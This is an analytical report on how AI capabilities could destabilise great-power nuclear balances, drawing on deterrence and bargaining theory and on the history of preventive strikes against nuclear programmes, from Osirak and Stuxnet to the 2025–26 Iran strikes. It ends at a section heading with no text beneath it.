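# Which AI capabilities destabilise great-power military balances, and when they lead to cooperation or attack

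## What keeps a military balance between great powers stable?

Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build more weapons. The idea comes from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and analysts now use it to judge how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect the balance among the United States, Russia and China. AI could change that balance through hacking, codebreaking, faster weapons research, finding hidden nuclear forces, and designing biological agents. A rival might respond to some of these capabilities by attacking and to others by proposing joint limits. Predicting which response a capability is likely to prompt requires older theory, most of it from before 1980.

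### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by ensuring that it would lose more than it gained. For most of history, countries did this by having an army that would probably win. Nuclear weapons changed this, because a country could now lose its cities in an afternoon whatever its army did. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, quotes this passage in an essay on superintelligence.

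An arsenal deters only if enough of it would survive an attack. If a country keeps all its nuclear bombers at three airfields, a rival that could destroy them all in one morning has a reason to do so, and in a crisis the bombers make an attack more likely rather than deterring it. Deterrence therefore depends on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. States get it by hiding missiles in submarines, driving them around on trucks, burying them in hardened silos, or building too many for any attack to destroy them all. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders, must also survive.

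When both sides have a second-strike capability, each is vulnerable to the other and neither can win. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that the United States had lost most of its early nuclear advantage by the early 1960s, and that policy moved to this idea of mutual assured destruction. Both superpowers still sought an advantage through more warheads on each missile and better defences, and the resulting instability pushed them into arms control.

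*Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) sums up the Cold War idea of stability as the view that anything that protects a rival's weapons makes war less likely. A missile shield, though it sounds defensive, is dangerous when combined with counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. A first strike might then destroy most of the enemy's missiles, and the shield might stop the rest.

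### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

A Carnegie Endowment chapter (2013) defines two components of strategic stability, crisis stability and arms-race stability, in response to critics who have long called the term vague. Washington and Moscow took a narrower view when they first agreed on a use of the term, in a 1990 joint statement that tied it closely to first-strike stability, according to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025).

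Crisis stability means that no one gains by striking first. According to a 2017 talk at the American Physical Society, the classic statement of this idea is "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a 1958 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both may want the burglar just to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

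Secure second-strike forces reduce the incentive to strike first. Let *S* be the damage a country suffers if the enemy strikes first, *F* the damage it suffers from retaliation if it strikes first itself, and *p* the chance that the enemy is about to strike. The expected damage is *pS* from waiting and *F* from striking first, so striking first looks better only when *p* is greater than *F/S*. If the enemy's forces are secure, *F* is nearly as large as *S*, and even a leader who is 90% sure of an incoming attack does better to wait. If striking first would cut the damage to a fifth of *S*, a 21% chance of attack is enough to favour it. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives each side a reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

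Arms-race stability means that no country gains by rushing to build weapons. It depends largely on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a dollar of the other side's spending on weapons. If 30 cents' worth of extra warheads cancels a dollar of missile defence, the defence gives no lasting advantage. If one cheap missile can destroy several expensive ones in their silos, both sides have reason to build quickly and to worry about falling behind.

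Crisis stability guards against pre-emptive attack, in which a state strikes because it believes its rival is about to. In June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Israel's government justified the strike by its fear that Egypt was about to attack, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was going to.

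Preventive attack has a different motive. A state attacks now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. When Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapon, and Israel was acting against what Iraq might be able to do years later. Promises do little to remove this motive, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength (the commitment problem). Even when a balance is stable in a crisis, a state may therefore be tempted to attack because it fears the balance will shift against it over the next ten years.

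### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe can still end up arming against each other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard explanation. Many of the things a state does to try to make itself more secure make other states less secure. Those states respond, and the first state is no better off than before.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's forces is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis split this into two questions: whether a dollar of defence offsets a dollar of offence, and whether it is better to attack or to wait with the forces that exist today. The first question is close to arms-race stability and the second to crisis stability. The other variable is whether outsiders can tell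 offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself in a way that shows it is peaceful.

There are four possible worlds, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell the two apart. The most dangerous is the one where attack has the advantage and no one can tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one. The safest is the one where defence has the advantage and states can tell the difference. Geography and technology decide which world states live in, so a new technology can destabilise the balance even if no one's intentions change. On Jervis's account, cooperation is also easier when states lose little by being cheated, gain little by cheating, and expect each other to keep their word.

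Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". A submarine-launched missile that can hit only cities is defensive because it is useful only for retaliation, while a missile accurate enough to destroy a missile silo is offensive.

### The nuclear balance in December 2026

No government publishes complete figures on its nuclear forces. The best public estimates are in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), whose table now gives figures for 2026.

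| | Deployed strategic warheads | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,670 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

US Strategic Command puts the Russian stockpile a little higher, at about 4,600 warheads (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). China's stockpile is the one changing fast. China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has since built some 320 missile silos in three desert fields, according to Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026). The US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of the US or Russian stockpile (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) believe that China stores nearly all its warheads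 apart from their launchers, so most are not ready to fire.

Some American officials read China's nuclear build-up as a sprint to parity. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, thinks Chinese leaders mainly fear that US counterforce weapons and missile defences could wipe out a small arsenal. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises another explanation, from the analyst Tong Zhao, that Beijing believed looking weak was inviting American assertiveness. It is hard to be confident in any of these explanations, because by Zhao's account many top Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy. The United States is responding anyway. SIPRI reports that American nuclear advocates want more warheads deployed in reaction to China's, while the Trump administration plans a missile shield, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. Zhang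 expects the final size of China's force to depend heavily on what Washington builds, which makes this a clear case of the security dilemma.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russian officials said they would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump declined the offer and that no negotiations on a successor are under way. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's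 *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits.

### What AI adds

Much of the worry about AI concerns systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the gap between superintelligence and people could be as large as the gap between people and frogs or fieldmice. The fear is that whoever builds such systems first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. This fear has led to a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would deter a bid for AI dominance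 by threatening to sabotage it. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take years to pass through procurement and production.

As of December 2026, the most capable models come from American companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind. Russia, one of the two largest nuclear powers, has no developer near the frontier.

A military balance can be upset well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as hacking and ordinary elsewhere. So it makes sense to judge capabilities one at a time, by four tests:

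1. Does the capability threaten retaliatory forces?
2. Does it shift power quickly?
3. Does it hide the true balance?
4. Does it shorten the time for decisions?

Threats to a state's forces and short decision times mostly strengthen its motive for pre-emptive attack, while a fast shift in power strengthens its motive for preventive attack. Uncertainty about the balance can strengthen either motive.

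A capability that finds submarines or mobile launchers lowers *F* in the sum above, so it takes less suspicion to make striking first look sensible. Britain, France, the United States and Russia all rely heavily on submarines that are hard to find. Better sensors and data analysis might expose them, though AI could also help hide them with decoys and false signals. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence here. Rendall and colleagues grant that fears of a first strike may be unjustified, but point out that they could still make states quick to use their weapons. A capability can therefore fail this test just because a rival's leaders believe it works.

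Pruet and colleagues consider the speed of a power shift by imagining two nations, one ahead in AI and one permanently behind. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the nation behind has little to gain from attacking, since it would lose more in the fight than by living with its rival's lead. If AI brings a sudden and decisive advantage, waiting may be the worse choice. They call such an attack "preemptive", but it is preventive, because the nation behind attacks to avoid becoming unable to resist a strike later, not because it expects one now.

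The military balance was hard to judge even when it consisted of missiles. Kristensen and colleagues recall a 1984 projection by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. AI capabilities are harder still to judge, because satellites cannot count them and the tests meant to measure them are often unreliable. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft detected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the first superintelligence will probably leave no such trace. When the balance is this unclear, two states could go to war, each confident of winning, or one could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Uncertainty can also deter attack, since an attacker who cannot be sure of having found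 every submarine has a strong reason to hold back.

Leaders already have little time to make decisions in a crisis. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and detecting it and deciding whether the warning is real takes up part of that time. Routine military preparations add to the pressure. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes how they can interfere with the diplomacy meant to avert war. Faster AI-run operations would leave even less time. Good AI might give leaders more time through better early warning, but leaders who expect to have none may prefer to hand over part of the decision in advance. Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system that Moscow reportedly still maintains, is a precedent. It was designed to pass launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership.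 Rendall and colleagues expect this kind of automation to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

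## When does a shift in power lead a state to attack?

Even the winner of a war loses lives and wealth. If two governments can both see roughly how a war between them would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid those losses. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war, and much later work on preventive attack starts from that article. An explanation of such an attack has to show both that one state feared another's growth and why the two could not reach a deal that both preferred to fighting.

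### Why there is usually a bargain to be had

In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting. This range exists because war is costly. If fighting cost nothing, each state would insist on at least $50, and they could agree only on an even split.

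Even when one side is much stronger, there is a range of settlements that both prefer to war. If one side had a 90% chance of winning, war would be worth $70 to it and minus $10 to the other, so both would prefer any split that gave the stronger side more than $70. In general, if state A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A and B the shares *a* and *b* of the stake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This assumes that leaders do not like gambling with their countries, which Fearon thinks is true of nearly all of them, with Hitler as a possible exception.

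Disagreement about who would win can eliminate the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy them. Governments could try to resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

Russia and Japan were in this position in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's odds of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence on both armies but could not use it to get a better deal. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed it could win, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it. A state that has secretly broken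 into a rival's military networks has the same problem, because proving the breach would reveal what the rival needs to repair.

Private information cannot explain every war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that some adversaries became more likely to fight as they learned more about each other. More information about Hitler's aims, for example, would not have prevented Britain's war with Germany. Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted. By August 1939 it was much more certain, and the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler's demand for land in the east.

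Some prizes seem impossible to divide. The immediate quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over the throne of Spain, which only one prince could hold. A decisive strategic advantage looks indivisible too, since two rivals cannot both have one. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars, because states can pay each other off or trade one issue against another. They could even draw lots, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. Powell objects that nothing would make the loser of the draw hand over the prize, so the real problem is that states cannot commit themselves to keeping an agreement.

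### A promise that the rising state cannot keep

Preventive war comes from the same inability to make binding promises, known as the commitment problem. A rising state would promise moderation to avoid an attack while it is still weak, but its rival knows the rising state could break that promise once it is stronger, and may attack while its own chances of winning are good.

A shift in power can lead a state to attack even when neither side is greedy or misinformed, and even when the declining state does not expect to be attacked. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried that Russia's growing military power would let it push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but everyone could see that once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have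 to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy. Fearon thinks this fear did not cause the war by itself but made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

An example shows when the problem is serious enough to cause a war. Suppose two states are competing over something worth 1 a year, and the winner of a war keeps all of it permanently. Both value each year's benefits at 0.9 times the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so the total value today is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.6 today, but with probability only 0.1 from next year on.

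If the declining state would lose 2 by fighting, a war now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to it. If it waits, it can get at most the whole benefit this year, which is 1. A war next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, which is worse than getting nothing, so the declining state would then let the rising state take everything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, compared with 4 for fighting now, so the declining state attacks.

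If the declining state's losses from war are 8, fighting now is worth 6 − 8 = −2. Waiting is worth at least zero, so the state waits, even though it is losing the same amount of power as before.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Attack |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 8 | −2 | 1 | Wait |

The example makes the strong assumptions that both sides know the odds and the date of the shift, that they care only about the average result, and that a war settles the dispute permanently. It also assumes, as Fearon's model does, that the rising state extracts as much as it can from its rival as soon as it is able to.

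Powell's method shows how much the last assumption matters. He calculates the most that the rising state could credibly offer, given that it will never accept less than it could get by fighting. If war costs the rising state 2 as well, it could get 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 by fighting next year, so it can credibly leave its rival the other 3. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the rival, which is less than the 4 it would get by attacking now, so even the most generous credible offer does not prevent the attack.

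Restraint by the rising state would prevent an attack if war were a little more costly. If the rising state demands as much as it can, the declining state attacks whenever war costs each side less than 5. If the rising state makes its most generous credible offer, the declining state attacks only when that cost is below about 2.2. Between those two figures, peace depends on whether the rising state can make its restraint believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for a United States with a large lead in AI.

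The size and speed of the shift matter just as much. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 0.6 to 0.5 next year. The rising state could then get only 3 by fighting, so it could credibly offer as much as 7, and waiting could be worth 7.3. A fall from 0.6 to 0.1 leaves room for a deal each year if it happens in equal steps over five years, but not if it happens in a single year.

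Powell turns this into a general condition. War follows when the amount the rising state could get by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, that amount rises from 2 now to 7 next year, or 6.3 after discounting, a gain of 4.3. The surplus is 4, the whole stake of 10 minus the 2 and 4 that the two sides could get by fighting today. The gain is larger, so the bargain fails. This gives a reason for the contrast that Pruet and colleagues draw between gradual and sudden gains from AI.

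A rising state can also avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European powers that made gains sometimes let their rivals take territory in compensation, and Fearon interprets this as a way to remove the motive for preventive war.

Concessions can also make things worse if the thing conceded is itself a source of power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the result was the Winter War. Advanced AI chips would raise the same worry, since a state that received them in a settlement could use them to build its strength. Powell shows that war in such cases depends on how abruptly a concession changes the odds of winning. If each concession changes them only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting the bargain. Something that changes them all at once, such as a mountain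 pass, is harder to trade away, though the change has to be fairly large to cause war if fighting would destroy a substantial share of what is in dispute.

Powell also describes how the yearly cost of deterrence can give a state a motive for war without any shift in power. If holding off a rival costs a state 0.3 a year forever, for a discounted total of 3, the state may prefer a war that would remove the threat at an expected cost of 2. An expensive arms race can therefore lead to an attack even when neither side is winning it.

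### Why sabotage can pay when war does not

The declining state in the second case, where war costs 8, could also try to delay the shift by sabotage, which can be worthwhile even if it does not win the stake. If the shift comes a year late, and the declining state keeps the whole benefit for that extra year, the delay is worth 0.9 today. If an operation costs 0.1 and works half the time, its average net value is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, which raises the value of waiting from 1 to 1.35.

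The main risk is that the victim responds by starting the war both sides wanted to avoid. War is worth −2 in this case. On these figures, sabotage is still worthwhile if the chance of setting off a war is below about 10%. An overt air strike on a nuclear power would probably carry a higher risk than that. Deniable sabotage might stay below it, because a victim that cannot prove who did it, or can pretend not to know, is under less pressure to retaliate.

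So a state that would never start a war over a shift in power may still have good reason to interfere with it. But if interference only delays the shift, the state will face the same decision a year later, and by then the rising state may have moved its programme underground or disconnected it from outside networks.

### Fear of being struck first

A state can attack pre-emptively even if neither side expects the balance of power to change. Fearon's two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, whereas the householder and the burglar might both be content to part in peace. Both gunslingers prefer peace to a gunfight, but neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

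In the $100 example, suppose that whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.75. Attacking is then worth $55 to either side, so each would need more than that to prefer peace. With only $100 to share, no settlement will hold. If the first striker's probability of winning were only 0.6, attacking would be worth $40, and any split that gave each side between $40 and $60 would still work. A modest first-strike advantage therefore narrows the range of workable settlements, and a large enough one eliminates it.

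Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another shift in power, but one that happens much faster. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which makes the rival stronger.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused a war on their own. He thinks they mostly make other disputes harder to settle. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds none who thought war was inevitable for that reason. They had all lived in peace with the same armies a month earlier. He also points out that some "offensive" technology could make war less likely. If a new weapon makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, without helping the side that attacks first, states that care mainly about survival have more reason to avoid war.

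In his 1958 paper on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, Schelling asked whether fear could build on itself, so that a small initial chance of attack grew through a "multiplier" effect, even between two rational players who both understood what was happening. One side might attack because it thinks the other fears being attacked.

Fear of being attacked can be enough to make a state attack, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose each leader sees a 10% chance that the other will attack whatever happens. Neither knows how likely an attack would have to seem before the other struck first out of fear, so each treats every threshold from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The 10% danger is enough to make the most easily frightened rivals attack, which raises the danger to 19%. That prompts a few more to attack, which raises it to 27%, and so on until attack is certain. Secure second-strike forces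 can stop this spiral. If they mean that no one would strike unless at least 80% sure of an incoming attack, the 10% danger prompts no one else to attack and stays at 10%.

Other theorists are sceptical of the spiral. Fearon notes that Powell argued in 1989 that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries, and Fearon thinks two states that both preferred peace could usually just talk to each other. The spiral in the example does depend on each side's uncertainty about the other's nerve, and a hotline might reduce that uncertainty. But messages sent in a crisis are hard to believe, since a state planning a surprise attack would also deny it.

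### Programmes that might not exist

The shifts in power discussed so far are ones that both sides can see coming. Economic growth is one example, but it rarely changes a military balance quickly. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises an argument that he and Alexandre Debs published in 2014 about the more common case, in which a state chooses to create the shift by investing in weapons.

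If everyone can see the investment, they argue, there should be no war, because a state that knows its rival would attack as soon as it started a nuclear programme will not start one. The danger is that when a programme might go unnoticed, a state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and present its rivals with a finished arsenal. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion, and sometimes the suspicion will be wrong.

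The earlier example can show how little suspicion a state needs before it attacks. Suppose again that war costs 2, so fighting is worth 4. If the rival has no secret programme, the present bargain continues and is worth 6. If there is a programme, waiting is worth at most 1. The state then does better by attacking once it thinks the chance of a programme is above 40%. At that threshold, there is a 60% chance that the rival it attacks has no programme. If war costs only 1, a suspicion of just over 20% is enough. States are therefore more likely to attack a rival that has no programme when preventive war is effective and its costs are low.

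Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration argued that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and that waiting for proof would be too dangerous. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

If this argument is right, a state could sabotage a rival that is not trying to build a superintelligence because it thinks the rival might be, since it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is doing. That risk gives the rival a reason to let outsiders look inside its data centres.

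### What states have done about nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are probably the closest historical parallel to an attack on a rival's AI programme. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) made the first large statistical study of such attacks, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They collected every case they could find in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000.

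Fuhrmann and Kreps mainly find that the threat a state perceives affects its decision to attack more than the consequences it expects. In their 2009 working paper, they report that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two countries was a strong predictor of attack. Their estimate for it is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), and another group got the same numbers in 2020 when it reran the analysis with the original data and code.

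The study does not show that great powers will ignore the risk of retaliation. It covers nuclear facilities in states without nuclear weapons, so the retaliation that failed to deter attackers was conventional. It also counts serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks, and a government that seriously considers attacking may decide against it after looking closely at the likely consequences.

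Fuhrmann's later chapter, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, gives more weight to the downsides of an attack and its chance of success. Since 1941, states have targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times, mostly during ongoing wars. Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs attacked German heavy water supplies in occupied Norway, and Iran and Iraq attacked each other's reactors in the 1980s. Fuhrmann finds only a handful of attacks outside an ongoing war.

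| Target | What happened | Did the target have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The United States did not attack | No, until its first test in August 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack | No, until its first test in October 1964 |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union considered an attack | Yes, a small arsenal |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | No |
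| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed the al Kibar reactor | No |
| Iran, around 2009–10 | The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges | No |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked | No |

The Soviet Union is the hardest case for a simple version of the theory. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and knew that its main rival was trying to build one, but it did not attack. Part of the reason was that its advantage was limited. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Red Army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. An American military committee concluded in May 1949 that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The American monopoly also did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

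The shift also seemed further away than it was. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first one the next month. In terms of the example, Washington expected to lose a lot by going to war and did not yet expect to lose much by waiting. It also had moral and political objections to starting a war, which the model leaves out. Some American officials and commentators still called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, after the US nuclear monopoly had ended.

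President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. According to Fuhrmann, the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. In July 1963 an American envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested. The Johnson administration reconsidered the question in 1964. A State Department study judged that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance in Asia, and in September Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb a month later. This fits the theory quite well, since the expected shift in power was small and a war with China would have done considerable damage.

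Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq had fought Israel in two wars, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin described an Iraqi bomb as a threat to the survival of the Jewish people. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes and international inspectors were monitoring it, but this did not reassure Israel. Most of Iraq's nuclear programme depended on that one reactor, and Iraq was in a poor position to retaliate because it was fighting Iran.

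The raid's effectiveness is still disputed. It destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then put more effort into a secret uranium enrichment programme. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States did not bomb some of Iraq's nuclear sites because it did not know they existed or where they were. An attack can therefore lead a state to replace a visible programme with a hidden one, which, by Debs and Monteiro's argument, makes a later war more likely.

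Stuxnet is the best example of sabotage as a substitute for war. The computer worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while sending normal readings to the operators. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility. It probably put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action. Iran recovered within roughly a year and did not go to war over the sabotage. American prosecutors later blamed Iranian hackers for a wave of attacks on US banks that began in 2011, so the operation may have had consequences, but they were small compared with those of an air raid.

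Stuxnet did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, and much larger attacks followed. On 13 June 2025 Israel began twelve days of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, air defences, commanders and scientists. On 22 June American bombers and missiles hit the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel during the war. US intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. But Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Israel and the United States therefore acted on what Iran could soon do, without proof that it had decided to do it.

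Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran would be a harder target than Iraq or Syria because it had many nuclear facilities and no single critical one. After the June 2025 strikes, international inspectors could no longer say where the enriched uranium was. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a second and much wider war on Iran, again citing its nuclear programme among their reasons.

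### Rivals that already have nuclear weapons

None of the states that suffered a preventive attack in these cases had a nuclear weapon it could deliver. The closest case to an exception is the Soviet Union's plan against China. The two countries fought on their border in March 1969, and that summer a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had few ways of delivering one. The Soviet Union did not attack, despite its overwhelming advantage.

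States have attacked the nuclear sites or forces of nuclear powers during ongoing wars. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed by a long way. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Neither Israel nor Russia retaliated with nuclear weapons. Iraq and Ukraine were each already under attack from a stronger enemy, so they had much less to lose than a great power at peace.

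This is only weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent such attacks, because few states have ever had them and rivals have seldom had a good opportunity to strike. But the bargaining theory also predicts that they do. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than the two sides were competing over. If the damage is 12 in the example, fighting now is worth −6, which is worse than waiting, however much bargaining power the state would lose. For the United States, China and Russia, a shift in power should lead to espionage, sabotage and an arms race well before it leads to an open attack.

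This reassurance assumes that the worst result of waiting is losing the stake, which the example counts as zero. But leaders who expected a rival's decisive strategic advantage to end their rule or their country would put the value of waiting far below zero, and might prefer even a terrible war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they think either might risk nuclear war to avoid that kind of defeat.

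In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a real risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy considered bombing the missile sites but chose a naval blockade, which put pressure on Moscow and left time to bargain. The Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey. American ships and aircraft could watch the Soviet missiles leave on the decks of freighters, so Kennedy did not have to rely on Khrushchev's word that they were gone.

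## How quickly could AI-driven weapons research change the balance?

A sudden shift in power is more likely to cause a war than a gradual one, so the speed at which a lead in AI can become military strength matters. After making a discovery, a state still has to turn it into a design, test it, pay for it, build it in quantity and train people to use it. AI has made parts of research and design much faster but has so far sped up the later steps much less.

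### From a discovery to a usable weapon

AI has helped most with research and design because much of that work happens on computers. It is unclear how much AI speeds up science as a whole, and Pruet and colleagues found very few attempts to measure this. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who hopes to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the sceptics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worry that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer.

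Testing is partly a software problem. In 2023 AI agents flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot. DARPA, the US defence research agency, says its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The teams could rewrite the software quickly, but they still had to test it in flight. Some weapons are much harder to test than a fighter. No state can rehearse an attack on a rival's entire nuclear force, as Fearon points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

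Production can be slow even when the research finished long ago. In early 2022 the United States made about 14,000 artillery shells (155 mm) a month. It later set a target of 100,000 a month by the end of 2025, but in mid-2025 it was making only about 40,000. The atomic bomb also depended on factories. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, while about 4% went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb.

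Armed forces then have to learn to use what they buy. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a new way of fighting spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an armed service must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are one of his cases. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and by 1941 Japan and the United States were well ahead in carrier aviation.

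Many of the national security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed also thought adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. On this view, AI that improves an existing sonar's software could spread quickly, while AI that replaces half of a headquarters would take much longer.

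### How fast is AI speeding up research?

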